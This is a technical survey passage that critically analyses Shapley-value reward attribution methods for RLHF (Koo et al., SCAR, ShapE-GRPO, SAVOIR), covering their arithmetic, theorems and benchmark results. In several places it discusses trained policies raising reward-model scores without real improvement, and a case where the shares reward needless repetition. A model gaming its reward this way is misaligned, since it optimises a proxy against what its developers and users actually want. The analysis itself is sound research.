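Koo and colleagues set w₁ to 0.8 by hand before they introduced the search. For "I like apples", with a score of 2.1, the softmax turns the Shapley values of 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167 into fractions of 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50. With w₁ at 0.8, "I" gets 0.36, "like" gets 0.48, and "apples" gets 0.84, plus 0.42 from the terminal reward.

These rewards add up to 2.1 because the fractions add up to one and so do the weights, not because of the efficiency axiom. The total would be the same with LIME scores or random numbers. Unlike the sum of the Shapley values, this total doesn't include v(empty), which the policy could learn to influence. Koo and colleagues also offer a proof that the new reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof uses the raw scores φ_t, whereas training uses the softmax fractions multiplied by r.

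### What the softmax does to the shares

Like attention weights, the softmax fractions are always positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. In the wine stain reply, the blotting advice has a Shapley value of +1.8 and "iron it dry" has a value of −0.8. If all the weight is on the softmax fractions, the score of 1.0 is split into 0.93 and 0.07, so the harmful advice receives a small positive reward.

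The method works less well when a response's score is negative, because the softmax then assigns most of the penalty to the best text. If the reward model scored everything 1.5 lower, the reply would score −0.5 and the Shapley values would not change. The softmax rewards would be −0.47 for the good advice about blotting and −0.03 for the ironing. Negative scores were probably rare in the experiments, where average test scores were between 4 and 7, but they would be common with a reward model that has a higher zero point.

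A small positive reward doesn't necessarily make a phrase more probable, because PPO compares it with the critic's prediction. The larger problem is that the softmax moves credit to the wrong phrase. For example, after "Blot it with cold water", the policy might be equally likely to write "then iron it dry", for a total score of 1.0, or "then let it dry", for a total of 2.0. With the terminal reward, the better ending earns 1.0 more. Shapley values keep this gap, giving the endings −0.8 and +0.2. After the softmax, the endings get 0.07 and 0.34, a gap of only 0.27. The rest of the difference goes to the blotting advice, which the policy had already written when it chose between the endings. Giving the terminal reward a weight of 0.2 widens the gap to 0.41.

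In long responses, the softmax also removes most of the differences between tokens. Consider a 100-token response with a score of 6, where an empty response scores 0. One important token has a Shapley value of 1.0, a comma has a value of 0, and the other 98 tokens have about 0.051 each:

| | Shapley value | Reward after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Important token | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Typical token | 0.051 | 0.059 |
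| Comma | 0 | 0.056 |

The comma receives almost as much reward as a typical word, though it should receive none under the null player axiom. Multiplying the φ's by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax would restore some contrast, but Koo and colleagues don't mention doing so.

For responses of this length, the method may therefore come close to dividing the score equally. Chan and colleagues had already found that equal shares gave most of the gain that attention-based credit did, on the same dialogue task and with the same families of models. Koo and colleagues did not test equal shares as a baseline, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of the information in the SHAP scores from the benefit of spreading the reward over the response.

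### Choosing the weights

Testing one setting of the weights means training a policy with it, so an exhaustive search would take far too much computation. Bayesian optimization searches with few tests. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to predict a result, with an uncertainty, for every untested setting. The program then tests the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, which favors settings with a good predicted result or high uncertainty.

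Koo and colleagues ran 25 trials. They took the weights for the first five from a Sobol sequence, which spreads test points evenly over the possible settings, and used the Gaussian process to choose the weights for the other 20. Each trial trained the policy on 80 samples, in 10 batches of 8, and then measured the average reward on a random part of the validation data. Each later trial started from the best policy found so far. After the last trial, they used the best weights in a new, full PPO run.

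This saves computation, but it makes the trials hard to compare. The best trial for the mix of SHAP and attention was the 17th, and its policy may have had many earlier rounds of training, so its high validation reward could reflect the extra training more than the weights. Eighty samples are also very few for showing the effect of a change in weights, and each trial used a different random set of validation prompts, so the highest of the 25 results will be partly due to luck.

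The search also gets harder with each additional signal. The weights for SHAP and the terminal reward add up to one, so only one number has to be chosen, and 25 trials can cover its range well. Adding LIME and attention raises this to three numbers, and an even grid of 25 points would test only about three values of each.

### Results on two datasets

The experiments on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, used a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model as the policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Those on UltraFeedback, which has AI ratings instead of human choices, used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the policy and a fine-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the reward model.

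"Reward" in the table is the reward model's average score on test prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2 instruction benchmark, corrected for length. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10.

| Training reward | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate | MT-Bench |
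|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.2 |
| Terminal reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40% | 4.42 | 61.40% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% | 7.81 |
| LIME, fixed weights | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, optimized | 5.99 | 55.75% | 4.37 | 60.82% | 7.37 |
| LIME, optimized | 6.26 | 57.62% | 4.37 | 56.73% | 7.59 |
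| SHAP and attention, optimized | 6.47 | 56.90% | 4.48 | 51.08% | 7.71 |
| LIME and attention, optimized | 6.30 | 54.09% | 4.45 | 55.03% | 7.03 |
| SHAP and LIME, optimized | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% | 7.61 |
| All three, optimized | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% | 7.38 |

The optimized mix of SHAP and LIME has the highest reward on both datasets and beats the terminal reward on all five measures. This is the best evidence for the method, but the mix is the best of six optimized mixes, and the paper gives no error ranges for these figures. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of roughly 1.8 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone. The mix's 7.6-point lead over the terminal reward on HH-RLHF is probably too large to come from that noise, but its 2.3-point lead over SHAP with fixed weights could easily be chance.

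Koo and colleagues argue that rewards based on explanations avoid overfitting to the reward model. The HH-RLHF results fit this claim, since SHAP with fixed weights has a slightly lower reward than ordinary PPO but a clearly higher win rate. They suspect that the ordinary PPO policy had overfitted because it lost to its own starting model on AlpacaEval as a whole but won 56.34% of the time on the benchmark's helpfulness questions. On UltraFeedback, however, SHAP with fixed weights has a higher reward than PPO with the terminal reward but a lower win rate. The results there also depend on the benchmark, as the mix of SHAP and attention has the lowest AlpacaEval win rate but the second-highest MT-Bench grade.

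The paper's sample answers to a question about treating insomnia are another reason not to read too much into the reward column. The answer from the policy trained on SHAP with fixed weights breaks off mid-sentence and scores 4.63, while the answer from the SHAP and LIME mix is complete and scores 9.31. The policy trained on SHAP and attention scores 8.63 even though its answer wrongly lists doxepin, an antidepressant, as one of the "Z-drugs", a class of sleeping pills. Attribution methods only divide the score, so they can't correct this kind of error in it.

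### Did the search find good weights?

The search could choose the hand-set weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a successful search should do at least as well as they did, apart from noise, especially on reward, which it maximizes. On HH-RLHF, the reward rose from 5.91 to 5.99 for SHAP and from 5.86 to 6.26 for LIME. But on UltraFeedback, it fell from 4.46 to 4.37 for both methods.

The combination of all three signals could likewise have matched the SHAP and LIME mix by giving attention a weight of zero, yet on HH-RLHF it scored 5.74, below even the terminal reward. Koo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from this result, that the search had probably not explored enough, and acknowledge that 25 trials don't guarantee convergence.

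So the experiments don't establish that Bayesian optimization finds better weights than a sensible guess. A comparison with 25 randomly chosen settings would have tested this directly. Optimizing the weight of attention by itself would also have helped. Attention alone was tested only with fixed weights, so some of the optimized mixes' advantage over it may come from tuning.

### The lower critic loss

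During training on HH-RLHF, the critic's prediction error was much lower with SHAP and LIME rewards than with the terminal reward. Koo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the critic estimated future rewards well, which would make the policy updates more stable. Chan and colleagues had reported the same effect with attention-based rewards.

Much of the drop in the critic's loss could come simply from spreading out the reward, because the critic then has to predict only the part still to come. Suppose the critic is equally uncertain about the final score throughout a response, and the score is divided equally among the tokens. Halfway through, only half the reward remains, so the typical error is half as large and the squared error is a quarter as large. Averaged over the response, the squared error is a third of what it would be if the whole reward came at the end. With a weight of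 0.8 on the equal shares and 0.2 on the terminal reward, it is about 41%. These reductions require no information about which words matter, so a lower loss is weak evidence that SHAP identified the right ones.

Koo and colleagues also examined how each mix distributed reward across one UltraFeedback response, in which the model had to choose two sentences to continue a story. The mix of SHAP and LIME emphasized the part that explained the choice. Nearly all the mixes gave a large reward to the final token, which the researchers attribute to the way reward models are trained. But the terminal reward would have the same effect, and the mix that gave it zero weight spread the reward more evenly.

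### Later work

Koo and colleagues released their code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. Cao and colleagues, whose SCAR paper followed in May 2025, describe the two projects as concurrent. SCAR uses the approximate Shapley values directly as rewards, without an outer search, so a harmful span can receive a negative reward. Nath and colleagues report that their own method speeds up learning, and they cite Koo and colleagues for the same effect.

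A later experiment by Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, is relevant to whether the missing negative signs matter. They estimate how much the score of a reasoning step would change if a padding token replaced each of its tokens. They approximate this leave-one-out comparison for all tokens at once with a single forward and backward pass through the reward model. They then ignore the signs of the effects and give each token the step's score plus a bonus, which has the same sign as that score and is proportional to the size of the token's effect. For the wine stain reply, this would give "iron it dry" 31% of the bonus, compared with 7% of the score under the softmax.

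They also tried a version in which tokens that lower the step's score get a deduction instead of a bonus, and it performed worse. This is only weak evidence that negative credit is unnecessary, because at their default settings the deduction can't exceed half the step's score. A harmful token in a step with a positive score therefore received a positive reward in both versions.

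## May 2025: SCAR, Shapley values as the reward in PPO

Cao and colleagues released SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) in May 2025. It uses approximate Shapley values directly as rewards, so the shares keep their signs.

### From shares to rewards

For each response, the method works like this:

1. A program divides the finished response into tokens, phrases or sentences, depending on its length.
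2. The reward model scores coalitions of units, with blank spaces in place of the missing words. The empty coalition counts as zero.
3. SHAP's partition method turns the scores into nested Owen values, which SCAR uses as approximate Shapley values.
4. Each unit's value becomes a reward at the unit's last token.
5. PPO trains on a mix of these rewards and the terminal reward, plus the usual KL penalty.

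In symbols, the reward at token t is

R_t = KL penalty + α · (value of the unit that ends at t) + (1 − α) · r

where the middle term is zero if no unit ends at t, and the last term applies only at the final token. With α at 0, this is the ordinary terminal reward. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 for film reviews and for answers to instructions, and to 1.0 for summaries.

A value placed at the end of a unit counts toward every token in the unit, because each token's return-to-go includes all the rewards that follow. If the value were placed at the first token, PPO would not use it when updating the rest of the unit.

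In the wine stain reply, the blotting advice has a value of 1.8 and the ironing advice −0.8. With α at 0.8, "water" receives 1.44 and "dry" receives −0.44, which is −0.64 plus 0.20 from the terminal reward. The two rewards add up to the score of 1.0.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the method with a film review that begins "While some scenes were". The policy continues with "initially disturbing to sit through" and goes on to praise a "deeply powerful and moving story". The whole review scores 10.0. SCAR gives negative rewards within the phrase "disturbing to sit through", as low as −1.8, and positive rewards to "powerful" (2.2) and "moving" (4.0). Attention-based credit gives almost nothing to the early words and a large reward to the final period.

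SCAR still gives that period 0.8 and the word "and" 0.5. Neither expresses an opinion, so part of their reward may be for avoiding broken grammar. The negative rewards also need careful interpretation, because an opening like "While some scenes were" calls for a criticism, and SCAR compares that criticism with a blank, not with other criticisms the policy could have written. PPO's critic has to make the comparison with those alternatives.

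### Results on three tasks

| Task | Policy | Reward model | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | GPT-2 small | Sentiment classifier | 16–24 tokens |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters, 74% accurate on held-out pairs | 53 tokens |
| Answers to instructions (HH-RLHF) | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8–256 tokens |

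For the film reviews and the instructions, Cao and colleagues used the code that Chan and colleagues had written for attention-based credit. They had trouble reproducing the earlier results on summaries, so there they switched to the code of Huang and colleagues. All four methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same PPO settings. These are the trained policies' average rewards on test prompts, over five random seeds:

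| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform | Attention | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Instructions | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR reaches the highest reward on every task and learns fastest. The result on summaries is the most informative because dividing the score equally gained only 0.08 over the terminal reward there. Earlier feedback therefore can't account for SCAR's gain of 2.75, so the shares must have contained useful information about which phrases mattered. SCAR almost certainly assigned these shares to phrases rather than tokens, because the token-level version took too much computation to repeat over several seeds. In a single run of each, the two versions reached similar rewards, and the phrase-level version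 used about a seventh of the GPU hours.

On the instruction task, both older ways of dividing the reward did worse than the terminal reward. Chan and colleagues had found the opposite, but they averaged the reward over training, whereas the table above covers finished policies. A method that learns quickly and then levels off would do well on their measure and badly in the table.

The paper doesn't define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, attention's average on film reviews has a standard error of about 0.7, and SCAR's lead of 0.79 could be chance. But that reading would also mean that five PPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended within about 0.01 of each other, which would be remarkable, so the figures may measure something narrower than the variation between training runs.

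### Large reward gaps and modest win rates

Cao and colleagues also asked language models to compare the policies' outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 1,000 pairs of summaries, in random order, and GPT-4 Turbo judged 1,000 answers to AlpacaEval prompts. SCAR won all four comparisons, but by much less than the reward scores suggest. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap between two scores into a predicted win rate:

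| SCAR against | Reward gap | Predicted win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61.2% |
| Attention, summaries | 1.50 | 82% | 60.3% |
| Terminal reward, instructions | 0.38 | 59% | 56.3% |
| Attention, instructions | 0.72 | 67% | 54.9% |

The prediction is rough because the gap varies across prompts, but that variation can't explain the shortfall on summaries. If the gap had a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the predicted win rate would still be about 85%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the judge's win rate is only about 1.5 percentage points.

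More likely, the policy learned to raise its reward model score in ways that didn't help it win the judge's comparisons. On held-out pairs, the reward model's ranking matched the human choice 74% of the time. If SCAR's summary scored higher in nearly every pair and the judge agreed with the reward model about as often as people did, SCAR would win about 74% of the comparisons. Its lower actual win rate suggests that the reward model is less reliable on the trained policies' summaries than on ordinary ones, although Gemini may also apply different standards from the people who labeled the data.

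The results for attention-based credit suggest the same. Its summaries scored 1.25 higher than the terminal-reward policy's, but SCAR's win rates against the two were almost equal, so the judge seems to have found the higher-scoring summaries little better.

Cao and colleagues plot the reward against the KL divergence from the reference model during training. SCAR earns more reward than ordinary PPO at the same divergence, and they take this as evidence that it doesn't raise the score by writing gibberish. But the plot covers only film reviews. A plot for summaries would have been more useful, because the reward gap is widest there and the KL penalty was weakest, with β at 0.05 against 0.2 on the other two tasks.

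Win rates also depend heavily on the baseline. Chan and colleagues reported that attention-based credit had a 69.3% win rate against the terminal reward on dialogue, using AlpacaEval with a GPT-4-based judge. That is a larger margin than SCAR achieved over either method, but SCAR's terminal-reward baseline was probably stronger than theirs.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for SCAR's rewards if and only if it is optimal for the original rewards. Compared with the original, SCAR adds α times each unit's value and takes away α · r at the last token. By the efficiency axiom, the values add up to r, so over a whole response the changes come to

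α · r − α · r = 0

Every response earns the same total as before. Every policy therefore has the same average total, and the same policies come out best.

The theorem holds only because SCAR assigns the empty response a score of zero. If SCAR used a measured score for the blanks instead, the two totals could differ by an amount that varies with the length of the response.

The proof depends only on the sum of the shares, not on how they were computed. Equal or random shares with the same sum would also satisfy the theorem. So would swapped shares in the wine stain reply, with −0.8 for the blotting and 1.8 for the ironing. In *RUDDER*, which presents a method for tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) had already proved the general result that redistributing a reward preserves the optimal policies if each episode's total stays the same.

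So the theorem can't explain why SCAR did better than the other methods. All four methods in the table share the same best policies, so if anything, the theorem implies that they should perform equally well. Chan and colleagues likewise expected no big improvement in final performance from their own method, except where steadier training happened to reach a better local optimum.

The SCAR paper presents its theorem as a case of potential-based reward shaping, which would be a stronger guarantee. In this technique, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, a developer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. As *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the extra reward for each step is then the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one. For text without discounting, this is Φ(s_{t+1}) −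 Φ(s_t). Adding up these differences from token t to the end cancels everything in between. If the potential is zero at the end, what remains is

change in return-to-go at t = −Φ(s_t)

This depends only on the text the policy has already written, so it acts as a baseline. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the comparison between possible next tokens at every point in the response, as well as the totals.

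SCAR's rewards don't have this form. A unit's value depends on the words that come after it, because the reward model scores coalitions that include them, but a potential can depend only on the text so far. Letting the potential also depend on time, as a 2012 extension does, would make no difference, since the text so far already determines the position. The proof in the SCAR paper is meant to show that the change in reward is a difference of potentials, but it establishes only that the totals are equal.

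Chan and colleagues' proof for attention-based credit has the same gap. Their potential includes the score of the finished response, which a partial text determines only if the policy always continues that text the same way.

### A choice that the return-to-go gets wrong

A small example shows how much this matters. A user asks how to make tea, and the policy has written "Boil a cup of water." Call this sentence u. The policy can now write one of two sentences:

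- a: "Pour it over the leaves and wait three minutes."
- b: "Steep the leaves in boiling water for a few minutes."

Sentence a makes no sense without u, but the two together make a good answer. Sentence b is nearly complete by itself and makes u almost redundant. Suppose the reward model gives u a score of 0 by itself, along with these other (made-up) scores:

| Second sentence | Score alone | Score with u | Value of u | Value of second sentence |
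|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.65 |

Sentence b, for example, adds 1.5 if it joins first and 1.8 if it joins second, which averages 1.65.

The reply with a scores higher, 2.0 against 1.8. With α at 1, however, the return-to-go after u is only the Shapley value of the second sentence, which is 1.00 for a and 1.65 for b. PPO will therefore push the policy toward b, which gives the worse reply. The Shapley value of u is 0.85 higher when a follows, but this doesn't count in a's favor because the return-to-go leaves out earlier rewards.

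The critic can't correct this, because its prediction after u is the same whichever sentence comes next. If the policy writes each sentence half the time, an accurate critic predicts 1.325, so a has an advantage of −0.325 and b has +0.325. Under the terminal reward, the advantages would be +0.1 and −0.1. Mixing in the terminal reward helps only if its share is large. At α = 0.8, the return-to-go is 1.20 for a and 1.68 for b, and a has the higher return only when α is below about 0.24.

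This doesn't contradict the theorem. Writing a after u still earns the higher total, so the optimal policy is the same under both rewards, but PPO would move away from it. If a policy already writes a in 99% of cases, the critic predicts about 1.01. When the policy writes b, the advantage is about +0.64, so training would make b more common.

Counting every reward in the response toward every token, including earlier rewards, would fix the comparison, but each token's weight would then be the full, undivided score. So any gain SCAR gets from its shares must come from leaving out the earlier ones, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

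The same arithmetic can give repetition a positive reward. Suppose a reply consists of one sentence that scores 1.0, and the policy can either stop or write the sentence again. Repeating it lowers the score to 0.6. The second copy adds 1.0 when it joins first and −0.4 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. From that point, the policy receives 0.3 for repeating the sentence and nothing for stopping, although the repetition makes the reply worse.

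### How much this matters for PPO in practice

With two units, the return-to-go gives the second unit the score it gets alone plus half of any bonus or penalty from combining it with the first. If the reward model just adds up the scores of the parts, there is no bonus or penalty, and the shares rank the options correctly. The ranking reverses only when one option scores higher alone, the other gains more from the combination, and the difference in scores alone is between 50% and 100% of the difference in gains. In the tea example, b scores 1.5 more alone and a gains 1.7 more from the combination, so the ranking reverses.

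The error is also smallest at the beginning of a response, where the return-to-go includes nearly every share. It can be larger for later choices, because more of the credit for them may have gone to earlier units.

The example therefore proves that SCAR can steer PPO in the wrong direction, even with exact Shapley values and unlimited samples. It doesn't show how often this happens in real text. In the experiments, SCAR reached a higher total score than the terminal reward on all three tasks, so the benefit of the shares must have outweighed the harm from any such errors. But most of these responses were short, and the experiments fixed the length of the summaries, so there was less room for needless repetition. The risk seems greater for long arguments, where a good step often depends on many earlier ones.

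Cao and colleagues did not measure how often the shares and the full scores rank two endings for the same beginning differently. This would be easy to test by sampling pairs of endings, computing both for each, and counting the disagreements.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues knew of the underlying problem. They considered several ways to divide a reward and warned that those relying on later events may produce rewards that the current state and action don't determine, and so have high variance. They preferred to reward each step by the change in a running prediction of the final outcome, which uses only what has happened so far. In an appendix, they concluded that an older shaping method, whose rewards depend on the next action, can't be used directly to choose the current one. But they also wrote that even an imperfect division "ensures correct learning" as long as it preserves the total, and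 the tea example shows that this is too strong.

### The December 2025 account

SCAR co-author Shuyuan Zhang described the method again in a December 2025 research proposal, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025). The proposal reports the same rewards and win rates, but states the invariance theorem without a proof and omits the plot of reward against KL divergence.

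The proposal's formula for the Owen value is wrong. It measures what a unit's whole group adds to the other groups, so every member gets the group's entire value. For "I like apples", with "like apples" as a group, "like" and "apples" would each get 1.75, and the three shares would add up to 3.85 instead of 2.1. The accompanying text is correct that the calculation also considers subsets within a group, and the SHAP package computed the values, so the error is probably only in the write-up.

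Zhang also makes the new claim that SCAR avoids the inaccurate rewards of earlier methods. Those methods scored partial responses, which the reward model never saw in training, whereas SCAR assigns credit to the parts of a complete response. But SCAR computes that credit from the scores of responses full of blanks, which are at least as unfamiliar to the reward model. The proposal still says SCAR is limited by its assumption that a reward model can score partial text meaningfully.

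Zhang calls SCAR a published work. An unofficial index of submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations lists the paper by Cao and colleagues as rejected but doesn't give the reviewers' reasons.

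## 2026: reasoning steps, dialogue turns and candidate answers as players

SCAR depends on a reward model that can score responses full of blanks. Several systems published in 2026 avoid these blanks by using larger units of text as players. ShapE-GRPO divides credit among alternative answers within one response, SAVOIR among a speaker's turns in a dialogue, and SSVPO among the steps of a mathematical solution. A list of answers still makes sense with one missing, but a dialogue or solution may not, because its later parts refer to earlier ones.

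### Candidate answers within one response

Shopping assistants and coding tools often offer several suggestions so that the user can pick one. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains models for this situation. Each response contains reasoning followed by K candidates, and it receives the score of its best candidate because the user needs only one good suggestion. Ordinary GRPO bases every token's update on this score, so if the candidates score 5, 4 and 3, the worst one gets the same credit as the best.

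ShapE-GRPO treats the candidates as players. A coalition's value is the highest score among its members, and the empty coalition counts as zero. With the candidates sorted from best to worst, the Shapley value of number j is

φ_j = (R_j − R_{j+1})/j + (R_{j+1} − R_{j+2})/(j+1) + … + R_K/K

where R_j is that candidate's own score. In the example, any of the three candidates would earn the first 3 points, so each gets 1. Only the best two would earn the fourth point, so they get 0.5 each, and the best one gets the whole fifth point. The shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, which add up to 5.

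The computation is tractable because a coalition's value can be calculated from its members' individual scores, so the reward function runs only once per candidate. Ai and colleagues show that the remaining arithmetic grows no faster than K², where K is the number of candidates. They use four candidates, so even going through all 16 coalitions would take almost no time.

Before training, Ai and colleagues multiply the shares by K, which gives 7.5, 4.5 and 3.0 here. These average to the response's score of 5, and the reasoning tokens keep the full 5. GRPO then subtracts the group's average as usual. If all candidates are equally long, the advantages in a response add up to the same total as before. Ai and colleagues checked the assumption of equal length on summaries, whose lengths varied little, but it may be less accurate for computer programs.

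Symmetry fits this game well, since a suggestion is worth the same to the user wherever it appears in the list. Ai and colleagues argue that Shapley values are harder to justify for tokens or sentences, because swapping those changes the meaning. The axioms hold in both cases, but averaging over all orders is easier to defend when no order is more natural than another. However, the policy writes the candidates one after another, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

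### How well the shares reward variety

Ai and colleagues use weekend trips from Seattle as an example. Three national parks make a poor list because a user who dislikes one will probably dislike them all. Replacing one park with a Boeing factory tour gives more users something they like, even though the tour is less popular than any of the parks.

Suppose that 60% of users like all the parks, another 15% like only the factory tour, and a suggestion scores 1 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. After two parks, the policy can add either a third park or the tour:

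| Third suggestion | Users who like it | Average score of the list | Average Shapley value of the third suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another park | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Factory tour | 15% | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The list is better with the tour than with the third park, but the park has the higher Shapley value and therefore gets more reinforcement. Ordinary GRPO would favor the tour on average, although with more noise. This is the same kind of error as in the tea example for SCAR, but here it occurs even with exact Shapley values and complete candidates. The shares still encourage more variety than popularity alone would. If the tour appealed to more than 20% of users, its Shapley value would exceed the park's.

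*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the responses that GRPO samples for a prompt. A coalition's value measures how much its responses cover together, so a response that follows a new line of reasoning can add value even if another is already correct. Two responses that follow the same path split the credit for it, as redundant sentences do.

### Results for ShapE-GRPO

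Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks, with four candidates per response. GPT-5.2 graded summaries of scientific papers from 0 to 1, and automatic tests checked Python programs. For movie recommendations, the score was the user's real rating on a five-point scale, or zero if the user hadn't rated the movie. Winner-takes-all is a baseline that gives all the candidates' credit to the best one. The table shows the average score of the best candidate:

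| Task | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, winner-takes-all | Qwen, ShapE-GRPO | Llama, GRPO | Llama, ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.707 | 0.780 |
| Programs | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 | 0.205 | 0.278 |
| Movies, with the user's past ratings | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 | 3.783 | 4.027 |
| Movies, without past ratings | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 | 3.783 | 4.071 |

ShapE-GRPO had the highest score in every row, but the GRPO baseline was weak. The policy generated only one response per prompt, so there was no group to average over. Ai and colleagues set the average to zero in such cases, so training made every response more probable in proportion to its raw score. GRPO with several responses per prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

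The Qwen runs also differ in how they discourage long reasoning. ShapE-GRPO penalizes only the reasoning tokens beyond a limit of 2,048, while the GRPO baseline subtracts the penalty from the whole response's reward, including the reward for a correct answer. This matters because Qwen often ran out of tokens. Before training, it solved 39.8% of the programming problems with a 16,384-token limit, but only 27.3% with the 4,096-token limit used in training. The Llama results are probably better evidence, since that model doesn't write a separate reasoning section.

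The comparison with winner-takes-all on the programming task can't be evidence for Shapley's way of dividing credit, because both rules divide it the same way there. Every program scores 0 or 1, and winner-takes-all splits ties evenly. If two of the four programs work, each gets half the credit, which is also its Shapley value. The rules can differ only in the scale of the rewards, so the gap between 0.418 and 0.510 must come from that scale, from chance or from some other difference between the runs.

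The movie scores also depend heavily on popularity, because unrated movies count as zero. Without past ratings, the prompt is the same for every user, so the policy's best option is to recommend the same widely watched movies to everyone. Llama did slightly better without the user's history than with it.

Ai and colleagues leave open whether other ways of dividing credit would work better and how to score candidates without a reliable reward function.

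### Utterances in a dialogue

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, train a model on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played negotiations and other social situations in which each speaker has a private goal. A language model grades the finished dialogues. An earlier method, Sotopia-RL, has a language model divide the grade among the utterances. SAVOIR treats the trained agent's utterances as players and values a coalition like this:

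1. Keep the coalition's utterances and the partner's reply to each, and drop the rest of the dialogue.
2. Let the agent and a partner model continue from this history to the end of the dialogue. Do this twice.
3. Grade both dialogues and average the results. Reaching the goal has a weight of 0.5, the relationship 0.3 and the exchange of knowledge 0.2.

KernelSHAP then estimates the Shapley values. For n utterances, it uses 12n + 2 coalitions, up to a maximum of 200. These always include the empty and full coalitions, every single utterance, and every coalition that lacks only one. Eight utterances need 98 coalitions and therefore 196 simulated endings. (The paper gives these figures for 16 utterances, but its own formula gives 194 coalitions for that number.)

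The grader always receives a dialogue with an ending, which is a more natural input than a response full of blanks, but the beginning may not make sense. In the paper's worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Her fourth utterance starts with "Great, let's get started then". In a coalition with only this utterance, she agrees to a plan that nobody has proposed. The partner's replies may also refer to an offer that has been removed.

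Continuing the dialogue comes close to the ideal of resampling the missing words from the policy. If a coalition lacks Mia's offer to help with the speech, the agent can make a similar offer later, so the original offer gets credit only for what it adds beyond the agent's usual behavior. But the agent can add utterances only at the end, when the partner may already have refused.

The value of the empty coalition is the grade the agent can expect when it starts the dialogue afresh. In Mia's example, this is 5.0 and the full dialogue gets 8.0, so the four Shapley values (0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3) add up to 3.0, the amount by which this dialogue exceeded the agent's average.

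### From Shapley values to a reward model

SAVOIR rescales these values within each dialogue so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 10. Mia's utterances get 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Feng and colleagues then train a reward model to predict the rescaled values from the dialogue so far and the next utterance. GRPO uses this model's predictions as rewards, so reinforcement learning doesn't require evaluating coalitions.

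The rescaling discards the total and the signs of the Shapley values. Mia's last utterance has a positive value but gets the lowest possible reward. If all four values were negative, the least harmful utterance would still get 10. The training targets therefore rank utterances within a dialogue but don't show whether the dialogue went well. Efficiency and the null player axiom no longer hold for these targets, although Feng and colleagues present the axioms as a main advantage of the method.

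The ranking also compares Mia's last utterance with her earlier ones, whereas the policy has to choose among different utterances at the same point in the dialogue. The reward model may learn to compare those alternatives from other dialogues, but its training targets don't measure the differences between them directly.

The trained policy is a version of Qwen2.5-7B. These are its average grades for reaching its goal, out of 10, with some of the comparison models. "Hard" refers to a subset of 14 of the 90 scenarios:

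| Model | All, against itself | Hard, against itself | All, against GPT-4o | Hard, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, starting model | 7.91 | 6.21 | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| DSI, a method that teaches strategies | 8.35 | 7.31 | 8.15 | 6.87 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.80 | 7.81 | 8.31 | 6.68 |
| SAVOIR | 8.43 | 7.93 | 8.42 | 7.18 |

SAVOIR matched or beat every other method in these four settings and scored much higher than the starting model. Its lead over the best alternatives is much smaller and could partly be chance, since the hard set has only 14 scenarios and the paper gives no error ranges for the grades. Changing only the weights of the three grading dimensions moved the score in the hardest setting between 6.98 and 7.18. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the partner, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL 6.54.

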